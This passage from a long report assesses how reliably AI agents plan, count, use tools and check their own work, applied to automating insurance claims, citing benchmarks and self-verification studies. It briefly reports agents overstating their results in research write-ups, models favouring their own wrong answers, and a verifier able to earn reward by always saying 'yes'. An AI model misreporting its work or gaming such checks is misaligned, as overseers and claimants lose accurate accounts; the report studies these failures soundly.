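| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro led narrowly overall, but its results varied widely by type of problem. It did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in making sandwiches for children with allergies, where it solved 44 of 45 tasks and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the rover problems, it solved only 16, while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Several models produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, and one valid plan from GPT-5 had 1,729.

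With the disguised names, GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. Gemini's smaller drop may be partly due to memory, since its reasoning traces show that it often recognised four of the eight puzzles from their structure alone. But on the four it never recognised, it still solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with the original names. An insurer can still take the inexpensive precaution of giving an agent's tools and data fields plain names instead of internal codes.

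Even the best model failed 115 of the 360 tasks. When a conventional planner can't solve a problem, it runs out of time and returns nothing, but a language model may return a plan that looks complete and breaks a rule at step 140. Corrêa and colleagues could discard such plans because VAL caught them, but an insurer has no such check unless someone has written its claims rules in a formal language. The models also used far more computing power than the planners, which often needed only seconds on one processor. The test accepted any valid plan, but conventional planners keep a clear advantage where the task is to find the shortest one.

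### Why some models fail in an empty corridor

Language models did much worse on a much simpler test. In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced it to a straight corridor with one player, one box and one goal, so the solution is the same move repeated the right number of times. The researchers varied the corridor's length from 5 to 100 squares, presented each map in four orientations and gave each model eight attempts.

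The three models, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B, did well on short corridors but got worse when the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. On the longest corridors they almost always failed. Most of the errors were miscounts, and some models repeated the same reasoning until they reached their output limit.

Some models can write valid plans of 200 steps, while those tested in SokoBench fail at 40 identical moves, partly because SokoBench did not include the strongest models. SokoBench also draws the corridor as a row of typed characters, which the model has to count, whereas a PDDL file names every object. In addition, SokoBench requires the exact sequence, so one extra move counts as a complete failure. Monti and colleagues regard their corridors mainly as a sanity check and warn that the results may not carry over to richer problems.

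The weakness could still affect an insurance claim. A hospital bill with sixty near-identical lines requires the same kind of counting, and an agent that skips one line will get the total wrong. Ordinary software doesn't have this problem, so the insurer should use it for counting and adding.

### Letting a solver do the planning

A model can also translate the request into PDDL and leave a conventional planner, or solver, to find the sequence of actions. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built such a system, in which the model could revise its translation up to four times after reading the error messages. They tested it on four sets of PlanBench tasks. GPT-5.4 alone solved between 7% and 49% of the tasks, depending on the set. With the solver, it solved 90% of one set and all of the other three.

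The solver made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which solved about 97% of the problems without it. It also didn't help GPT-5.4 with trip planning, which involves fitting city visits around the available flights. GPT-5.4 solved 5% of those problems alone and 3% with the solver. Gemini 3 Flash solved 98% of them alone, so one leading model's results are a poor guide to another's.

A solver guarantees only that the plan fits the problem as the model described it. When Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a solver for the corridors, results improved only modestly. The model made PDDL syntax errors only seven times in 320 trials. More often, it wrote a syntactically correct description of the wrong corridor, and the solver produced a valid plan for that corridor. In the knee claim, a model that wrongly wrote "no other cover" in the initial facts would likewise get a valid plan and overpay.

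### Carrying out a plan when tools fail

An agent handling claims rarely has all the facts at the start. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to discover facts as they worked. The researchers wrote 327 tasks for an imaginary retailer and 1,665 tools, such as one that looks up the status of a refund. An agent couldn't see the full list of tools, so it had to search for one by describing the information it had or wanted, call it, and use the result to look for the next. Every task needed at least five tool calls, and the agent could take up to 100 turns.

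Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of ten models, with 77.06% of answers correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 63.08% and GPT-5.4 reached 51.90%. Accuracy generally fell as the shortest possible solution grew longer.

The researchers then replaced some useful tools with faulty ones, always leaving at least one way to solve the task. When only the longest route remained, GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped to 11.36%. Faults without an error message, such as a refund status of "tuna", were the most harmful. Agents sometimes passed such values on to other tools, which spread the error through the rest of the task. For an insurer, a policy database that returns last year's physiotherapy cap without an error message is therefore more dangerous than one that goes offline.

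Most failed runs went wrong partway through. In 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, then took a wrong turn and never made progress again. Across the four models that Liu and colleagues examined in detail, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped before 78% of the unproductive calls in failed runs. Agents tended to pick tools they had found recently over more useful ones they had found earlier. When the researchers told agents to keep exploring after a wrong answer, most models gained less than five percentage points.

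The three tests measure different things, so their percentages are not comparable:

| | Corrêa and colleagues | SokoBench | PlanBench-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information at the start | Every fact and every action | A map drawn in typed characters | A question and a way to search for tools |
| Feedback along the way | None | None, unless the model has a solver | The result of every tool call |
| Main difficulty | Finding a valid order | Keeping count | Choosing tools and noticing faulty ones |
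| Counts as success | Any valid plan | The exact sequence of moves | The correct final answer |
| Best result | 68% of tasks | Decline beyond 25–30 moves | 77% of tasks |

A claims agent's work most resembles the tasks in PlanBench-XL, but an insurer can make it much easier. The twenty steps of the knee claim need perhaps a dozen tools, and the agent can see all of them at once. The steps also come in nearly the same order for every claim, so the insurer can fix that order in ordinary software and use the model only for steps that involve reading and judgment. The model then has little planning to do, but each step can still go wrong.

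All three tests used models that their makers have since replaced with stronger ones, so the scores probably understate what the best models of December 2026 can do. Newer models have been tested on other kinds of work. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions. In November, the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

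### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of agents' progress. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks. It then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the leading models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that by November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

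The figure measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended, and agents usually finish much faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than an experienced employee would. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents do worse on messier work. For example, in the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

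The horizons are also uncertain, even if the trend is clear. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

METR also distinguishes one long task from many short ones. It counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a firm could split them among a thousand people. Claims work consists of many separate short tasks. An experienced handler might settle the knee claim in under an hour, far below the 27-hour horizon. The insurer needs to know how often an agent gets such short tasks right, and a longer horizon is only indirect evidence of that.

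### Why a 50% success rate is the wrong yardstick

An insurer that gave an agent 1,000 claims at the limit of its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, could expect about 500 wrong outcomes. A software developer can work with that error rate by running the agent again whenever the program fails its tests. A claims department cannot, because there is no such test for a wrongly refused claim, and the insurer may never learn of the mistake.

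Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates, and even an 80% success rate means that one task in five fails. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR put its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

METR publishes no 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR's type of curve does allow a rough calculation. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

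1 / [1 + (t/h)^k],

where *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two horizons imply a *k* of about 0.8, and the curve then reaches 99% at about 30 seconds. If the same steepness applied to a model with a 27-hour horizon, its 80% horizon would be about five hours and its 99% horizon about six minutes.

These last figures are only illustrations, and the curve is least reliable for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Real work may also be harder than test tasks of the same length. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their internal use of AI with horizons projected from METR's data. At 80% success, the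 projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

### Success on every attempt

An average also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. A stricter measure counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds on all of several runs. METR runs each task six times and has published a breakdown of GPT-5's consistency on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

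If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only 1.6% of the tasks. It actually did so on about a third, so much of the outcome depends on the task. Some kinds of insurance claim might therefore be safe to automate even though the agent's average is poor, provided that the insurer can tell which kinds.

Suppose two agents each settle 90% of test claims correctly. The first always fails on claims that involve two insurers and succeeds on the rest, so the insurer can send those claims to a person and automate the others. The second has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any claim. If the insurer runs it five times on each test claim, it will succeed all five times on only about 59% of them. The insurer can't avoid these failures by sending one type of claim to a person, and two customers with identical claims may get different answers.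 A validator can't easily distinguish the two agents by running each claim once, and so should run each claim several times.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks are hard partly because they offer more chances to go wrong. Suppose an agent has a probability *e* of making a mistake at each step, and one mistake is enough to spoil the claim. It gets the first step right with probability 1 − *e* and the first two with probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *e*). For all *n* steps, the probability is

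(1 − e)^n.

With an error rate of 2% and twenty steps, this is 0.98^20, or about 67%. An agent that gets 98 steps in 100 right would therefore spoil about 330 of every 1,000 claims. The table gives the share of tasks without a mistake for other rates and lengths:

| Error rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
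| 0.1% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To complete 99% of twenty-step claims without a mistake, the agent could err at only about one step in 2,000.

Error rates of 1% or 2% per step are realistic for agents that use tools. In PlanBench-XL, Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 20 turns per task and got 77% of tasks right, which is the success rate that would result if each turn had a 1.3% chance of ruining the task. For GPT-5.4 the equivalent chance is 2.8%. Error rates in the formal planning problems must often have been much lower, because an agent that erred at 2% of steps would complete a 200-step plan less than 2% of the time. A model's error rate therefore depends on the kind of step, and a model that almost never makes a mistake when moving a block in a formal puzzle may still misread one surgeon's report in fifty.

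Monti and colleagues suggest that the same formula may explain their corridor results, with a small chance of losing count at every square. The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate and that a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds of a mistake at another. In a claim, however, mistakes are often linked. An agent that misreads the hospital's bill will probably also strike out the wrong items, apply the caps to the wrong charges and calculate the wrong payment.

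Links between mistakes can greatly change how many claims come out right. Suppose a model handles 1,000 claims in 20 steps each and gets 2% of the steps wrong, which makes 400 mistakes. If each mistake falls in a different claim, 60% of claims are free of mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the figure is about 67%. If they come in groups of ten, with each group in a single claim, they affect 40 claims and the figure is 96%. An insurer that knows only the error rate per step can't tell which case applies. It should count how many whole claims come out right, and use the error rates for each step to find out where the others went wrong.

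Agents can also succeed more often by correcting their mistakes. If the agent found and corrected half of its mistakes before they did any harm, the effective error rate would fall from 2% to 1%, and 82% of twenty-step claims would come out right instead of 67%. It is less clear how often agents do this. In PlanBench-XL, only 3% of failures came from runs in which the agent resumed progress after a wrong turn, and Liu and colleagues conclude that agents rarely recover. But that count leaves out runs in which the agent recovered fully and succeeded, so it probably understates how often agents correct their mistakes. In the knee claim, the agent also has to correct a mistake before step 20, when it sends the money or the refusal letter.

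## How often do models catch their own mistakes?

Small language models miss most of their own mistakes, and some become less accurate when they check their work. Stronger reasoning models do much better. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test on competition mathematics, GPT-5 flagged 79% of wrong steps and only 6% of correct ones. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, and an insurer can't assume that a model will catch mistakes in insurance claims as often as it does in mathematics.

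### When checking is easier than answering

Finding a whole number that gives 130 when added to its own cube takes some trial and error, but checking the answer, 5, takes one line: 125 + 5 = 130. Processing an insurance claim can be similar. An agent may have to read eighty pages of policy to find the clause that excludes private rooms. If it cites clause 14, a verifier needs to read only that clause. But if the agent reports that no clause excludes private rooms, the verifier has to search all eighty pages.

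*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) describes three forms of what it calls a generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing an answer and checking it. In mathematics and logic, many problems take far more work to solve than to check. With facts, recognising a name is easier than recalling it, and a model can confirm an answer with a yes or no but must produce a whole sequence of correct words to give one. In matters of taste, a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it.

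The gap for facts was measured by asking GPT-5.4 about old basketball scores, among other things. For games from around 2013, it gave the right score half the time. When asked whether a proposed score was right, it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. As a verifier, it therefore had a catch rate of 88% and a false alarm rate of 20%. If it checked two different scores for the same game, one of them right, it would accept only the right one in about 70% of cases (0.80 × 0.88), only the wrong one in about 2%, and both or neither in the rest.

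The researchers made up the false scores, though. If GPT-5.4 misremembers a score itself, the same faulty memory may lead it to accept that score when checking it. It could therefore catch well under 88% of its own errors.

Models can also fail to reject an answer that was correct at another time. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and then trained them again with a different answer. The models gave the new answer when asked for the cure, but when asked to confirm an answer, they often accepted both the new one and the old one, probably because they were never trained on text stating that the old one was now false. GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models had a weaker form of this problem with weekly music charts. They were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held the rank a week earlier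 or later.

Insurers change their policies, so a model that learned the physiotherapy cap in training might confirm both last year's $400 and this year's $600. More reasoning doesn't reliably help, since higher reasoning effort made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. The agent should look up the current policy during the check instead of relying on memory.

Checking has no advantage over answering when it means solving the same problem again. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make this point about medical images in *Verification Mirage*. To confirm which side of a scan shows a fracture, a model must again find the fracture and tell left from right. In the knee claim, the calculation in steps 15 to 17 is easy to check, but the agent's reading of "knee pain for some years" is not, because a verifier must interpret the same ambiguous phrase.

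### From failed self-correction to reasoning models

The best-known negative result on self-checking comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which models answered a question, reviewed their answer and then answered again. On 200 school-level word problems from the GSM8K test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. On commonsense questions, one round cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

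On the word problems, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Some earlier studies had reported that self-correction worked, but Huang and colleagues found that those studies used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%, because it could no longer change a right answer to a wrong one. An insurer can't give an agent the same help, because it doesn't know the right payment for every claim in advance.

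Developers have since begun to train models to notice and fix errors while they write. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) shows how much difference this makes. A model that leaves an error in place may lack the knowledge to recognize it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. To find out which, Tsui put the same wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and let the model continue. If a model corrects the error only when the user makes it, the model must have the knowledge but not use it on its own answer.

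Tsui ran both versions on 14 open models that were not reasoning models, with about 2,000 problems ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. The size of the *self-correction blind spot* is

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

For example, if a model reaches the right answer in 80 cases out of 100 when the error appears as the user's, but in only 28 when it appears as the model's own, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80 = 65%. The average for the 14 models was 64.5%, meaning that their success rate fell by almost two thirds on average when the error appeared as their own. This figure compares two artificial conditions, so it doesn't show what share of their own errors models miss in normal use.

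Much of the blind spot disappeared when Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the error. It shrank by 89.3% on average, and the models' accuracy rose to more than two and a half times its previous level. Some models did almost as well as related reasoning models:

| Model | Accuracy after an error in its own text | With "Wait" added | Related reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% (DeepSeek-R1) |
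| Phi-4 | 33% | 70% | 71% (Phi-4-reasoning-plus) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 5% | 79% | 89% (same model, reasoning on) |

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some recovered slightly better from their own errors than from a user's. Tsui attributes the difference to training examples. People who write example answers usually submit polished text, so most of the ordinary example sets Tsui examined contain almost no passages in which a writer stops and corrects a mistake. Such passages are common in text produced by reasoning models.

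"Wait" is less effective than these figures suggest. Every problem in Tsui's test contains an error, so the results do not show how often the word would make a model abandon a correct answer, the main problem in 2023. Tsui also inserted the errors. For errors that models had made themselves, the method gives only a minimum. Models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these once Tsui presented the same text as someone else's, so they evidently had the knowledge to catch at least that share. The test also covers few commercial models, because outsiders can't write the beginning of an answer for most of them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

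Some recent small models still behave like those of 2023. Kim's *SIEVE* tested six models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 2 to 31 billion parameters. A simple self-check didn't improve any model's accuracy on GSM8K. One of the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, lost 15.5 percentage points. Several other drops were small enough to be due to chance, as were some apparent gains for Gemma models on programming problems.

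An insurer might prefer a small model because it can run on the insurer's own computers, which keeps medical records on site. The insurer should then measure whether self-checking helps that model, and switch off the self-checking if it doesn't. Better results from a leading model of the same year are no evidence of whether self-checking helps the small one.

Kim also found that a verifier's error rates depend on which model wrote the answers. Given the same instructions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview rejected between 0% and 14.4% of each small model's correct GSM8K answers. It accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong answers from Gemma models. If an insurer replaces the agent but keeps the verifier, it has to measure the verifier's error rates again.

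### Do models go easy on their own errors?

Jin and colleagues designed a study to test whether models miss their own errors in particular or errors in general. They gave six open models five sets of questions about medical images, such as radiology scans and pathology slides. In a fresh session, each model then saw the image, the question and its own answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, a catch rate of 29%. Almost half of all verdicts were wrong, counting both wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected.

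Jin and colleagues tested whether it mattered who had made the error. They had all six models judge the wrong answers of all six, without telling them which model had written which, and collected 122,364 verdicts. Some models approve more answers than others, and some write wrong answers that look more plausible, so the researchers used a statistical model to remove both effects. For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher if the model had written it itself.

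Odds are not the same as a percentage. They are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A verifier that passes 20% of other models' wrong answers has odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. With an odds ratio of 4, its odds for its own wrong answers are 4 × 0.25 = 1, which means that it passes 50% of them. In general, if *p* is the share of others' wrong answers that it passes and *r* is the odds ratio, the share of its own that it passes is

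rp / (1 − p + rp).

The table applies the formula to three verifiers, from strict to lenient. The outer columns use the lowest and highest ratios that Jin and colleagues found.

| Others' wrong answers passed | Own passed, ratio 2.32 | Own passed, ratio 4 | Own passed, ratio 8.53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 50% | 68% |
| 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 70% | 84% | 90% | 95% |

Whether a model checks its own work or another model's makes a large difference if it misses only 20% of other models' errors. A model that misses 70% of them is of little use as a verifier in either case.

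Part of the effect is a general preference for the model's own answers, since the models also tended to accept their own *correct* answers more readily than others'. But in a separate test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this preference was on average about 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, with a margin of error from 2 to 12 points. Some of the six models showed no clear difference.

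Models probably also miss their own mistakes because they tend to repeat them. When Jin and colleagues hid a model's wrong answer and had it solve the question again, it repeated the error, or gave an answer compatible with it, in 79% of cases. By a stricter count, it found the correct answer about 8% of the time. If an insurer ran its agent twice on each claim and compared the results, the two runs would therefore agree on many wrong payments.

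Repeating the check didn't help either. In a version with five rounds, each model could revise its answer after reading its own verdict. Depending on the question set, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and had the verifier's approval. The models corrected at most 6%. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, much as it had for GPT-4 in 2023.

The models did better with a narrower question. Jin and colleagues had each model produce a rival to its first answer, identify a detail in the image that would distinguish the two, and look for that detail without seeing either answer. If the two answers were "left lung" and "right lung", for example, the model would have to report only which side the abnormality was on. The models then accepted about 40% of wrong answers, but the published averages imply that they also rejected about 38% of right ones, which is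 too many for most practical uses.

The six models Jin and colleagues tested are all small, with roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none is a leading model. Medical images may also be unusually hard to check. In a smaller comparison, models accepted wrong answers about medical images more often than wrong answers about everyday ones, by 22 to 34 percentage points. The odds ratios are therefore good evidence that models *can* favour their own errors, but they don't show how much a leading model would do so when checking an insurance file.

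### How many errors do stronger models catch?

Pandit and colleagues, most of them at the software company Salesforce, tested stronger models on harder material. They took 80 problems from recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions in numbered steps. Mathematical experts then judged all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and marked 42% of the steps wrong. Nobody had planted the errors. The researchers then asked 29 models to judge the same steps:

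| Verifier | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 11.9% |
| o3 | 62.3% | 4.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 61.7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1% | 1.6% |

The models at the bottom have the lowest false alarm rates only because they approve almost everything. Models that were better at solving such problems also tended to be better at finding errors in them, which suggests that a verifier needs some skill at the task itself.

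GPT-5's 78.7% may overstate how well it finds mistakes. The experts marked a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error, so a single mistake could produce several wrong steps, and a verifier that found the original mistake could easily flag the others. When Pandit and colleagues asked for the *first* wrong step in a flawed solution, GPT-5 identified it 63% of the time. It did better at judging whole solutions, flagging at least one step in 94% of those that contained an error. In a claims department, a verifier that detects an error somewhere in a claim can stop the payment, but it may direct the handler to the wrong part of the file.

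Longer reasoning helped in this test, raising the combined score on right and wrong steps from 61 to 75 out of 100 for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Taking the majority view of up to sixteen quick verdicts from a smaller model in the same family made almost no difference. The contrast with GPT-5.4's memory for facts makes sense, since a model can recheck a proof by reasoning but can't work out a basketball score it never learned.

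The evidence on self-checking is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. This may reflect the favouritism that Jin and colleagues found, or Gemini's errors may be hard to spot, since GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini were both somewhat more likely to accept a correct step if they had written it. Claude Sonnet 4 approved most steps, regardless of which model had written them.

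Pandit and colleagues also found that each of the three models judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly, and they take this as a hopeful sign for verification. But this is a weak test. If 60% of a model's steps are right and it approves them all, 60% of its verdicts are right too. To do better than that, it only has to reject slightly more wrong steps than right ones.

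Such figures take a lot of expert time to produce. The experts needed an average of 90 minutes to grade a solution and another 63 minutes to review it, and the whole project took more than 500 hours. A claims file is easier to judge than an Olympiad proof, but an insurer that wants to know how often its agent catches its own mistakes at each step will have to pay experienced claims handlers to mark the steps.

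### What a catch rate is worth over twenty steps

Whether GPT-5's figures would be good enough for a claims agent depends on how many steps a claim takes. With an error rate of 2% per step, an agent completes about 67% of twenty-step claims without a mistake, if its errors are independent. Now suppose that it checks each step before moving on, with a catch rate of 80%, and puts every caught error right. One error in five gets through, so the effective error rate falls from 2% to 0.4%. The share of claims without a mistake rises to 0.996^20, or about 92%. In general, with an error rate *e*, a catch rate *c* and *n* steps, it is

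[1 − e(1 − c)]^n.

False alarms build up in the same way. With a false alarm rate of 5%, twenty correct steps all pass the check with a probability of only 0.95^20, or about 36%. The check therefore interrupts about 64% of runs in which the agent has done nothing wrong. The formula is

1 − (1 − f)^n,

where *f* is the false alarm rate. Across 1,000 claims, the agent takes 20,000 steps and gets 400 wrong. The check flags 320 of those, along with 980 correct steps, so three flags in four are false alarms.

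The table uses the rates from *Hard2Verify* to illustrate how the choice of verifier would change the result. Those rates come from mathematics and should not be expected to hold in insurance.

| Check after every step | Claims without a mistake | Correct runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0% |
| With GPT-4.1's rates | 71% | 30% |
| With Claude Sonnet 4's rates | 80% | 40% |
| With GPT-5's rates | 92% | 69% |

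If every flag goes to a claims handler, the insurer saves little labour. With a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a handler would have to look at about 74% of all claims at least once. (A model could instead send a person only the cases it is least sure of, if its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.)

The agent could also deal with its own flags, which takes only computing time as long as it leaves correct steps alone. If it had a one-in-ten chance of making a correct step wrong each time it flagged one by mistake, the share of claims without a mistake would fall from 92% to about 84%. If the chance were one in three, the share would fall to about 66%, and the insurer would have done slightly better with no check at all. Leaving correct steps alone matters more when the agent is more accurate before the check. GPT-4 had a similar problem in 2023, when it started from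 95.5% accuracy and had far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

An agent that detects an error may still fail to fix it. If the agent detects 80% of its errors but fixes only half of those, 79% of claims come out right instead of 92%. An agent that can't fix an error should at least refer the claim to a person.

The estimate of 64% may be too pessimistic, because real false alarms tend to cluster. Solutions in *Hard2Verify* average about nine steps. If GPT-5's false alarms had been spread randomly across steps, about 42% of the fully correct solutions would have contained at least one, but only 14% did. Many of its false alarms were in solutions that did contain an error, where an interruption does less harm.

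The estimate of 92%, on the other hand, may be too optimistic, because a catch rate is an average over different kinds of error. Suppose that of the agent's 400 wrong steps, 320 are slips in copying or adding figures and 80 are misread documents. A check that catches every slip and none of the misreadings has a catch rate of 80%. If the insurer later moves the copying and adding to ordinary software, the slips disappear and the catch rate falls to zero, even though the check hasn't changed. An insurer should therefore count catches separately for each kind of error and focus most on the kinds that lead to wrongful refusals.

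### How leading agents judge their own work

Leading agents in 2026 can work for days on a single project, but the evidence on how well they judge their results is not encouraging. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reported a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new way to train language models. Epoch compared their best efforts with a method that human researchers had described in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. The agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best result achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, but their write-ups overstated what they had achieved.

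MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a similar trial by Kirgis and colleagues. Leading agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers scored the agents' versions 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Kirgis and colleagues blame the results partly on the agents' poor judgment of what a publishable paper requires and partly on their not abandoning approaches that weren't working. Stronger self-checking might have helped with both problems.

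Research is a hard test of self-checking because a project may have no known right answer, and an agent that has spent six days on one has a lot of its own text to reread. A claims agent has a narrower job and can compare its answer with a policy, so it may well judge its work more accurately. But neither trial reports a catch rate or a false alarm rate. Studies that do report these rates used small models or ones that the leading companies have since replaced, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, so they don't show how often the leading models of December 2026 would notice that they had used last year's physiotherapy cap.

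Epoch could recognise the overstatement because it had results from the human method to compare against. When an agent refuses a claim and records that it has checked the decision, the insurer has no such comparison unless someone else decides the same claim without seeing the agent's answer.

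## What makes a model's checking more reliable?

A check becomes more reliable as it depends less on the model that gave the answer. Training small models to check their own work helps in mathematics, though some of the gains are smaller than they look. A verifier from a different family of models usually does better than the model itself. A program is most reliable, but only on exact questions whose rules someone has written down correctly. In the knee claim, a program can check the calculation of $6,480 but can't determine whether the patient needed the operation.

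### Training a model to check itself

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt against the known answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. If the score depends only on the final answer, the model gets no direct practice in judging answers.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, added that practice. Their training repeats these steps:

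1. The model writes a group of answers to a mathematics problem, say eight.
2. A program gives each answer 1 point if it matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The answers go into a store that keeps only recent ones, so that the model practises on the kinds of mistake it currently makes.
4. The model receives a problem and an answer from the store and gives a verdict, "yes" or "no", on whether the answer is correct.
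5. The program rewards the verdict if it agrees with the score from step 2.
6. The algorithm adjusts the model, using the rewards for both answers and verdicts.

In step 6, the algorithm compares each attempt with others at the same task. If *r* is the reward for an attempt, its advantage is

(r − group average) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If six of the eight answers are right, the average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 0.6, and each wrong one about −1.7.

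Rewarding every correct verdict with one point worked poorly. As the model improved, most stored answers were right, so it could earn nearly the full reward by always outputting "yes". Zhang and colleagues therefore made the reward depend on how many answers in the group were right. A correct "yes" earns twice the share of wrong answers, and a correct "no" earns twice the share of right ones. With six right answers out of eight, these rewards are 0.5 and 1.5. A model that always outputs "yes" then averages 0.375 points per verdict, the same as one that always outputs "no", while a model whose verdicts are all correct averages 0.75.

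After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model judged 87.2% of its own answers correctly on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 73.2% for the untrained model judging the same answers. However, the trained model solves 83.6% of these problems, so a verifier that approved every answer would have scored almost as well. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 38.0% to 56.7% at judging answers to harder problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It solves about 43% of those problems, so rejecting every answer would have scored about 57%.

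The verdicts also had only a modest effect on the final answers. Zhang and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem 16 times, then took a vote that gave more weight to answers the model judged more likely to be correct. Compared with a simple majority vote, this raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on MATH500 but lowered it by 2.7 points on the 2025 AIME.

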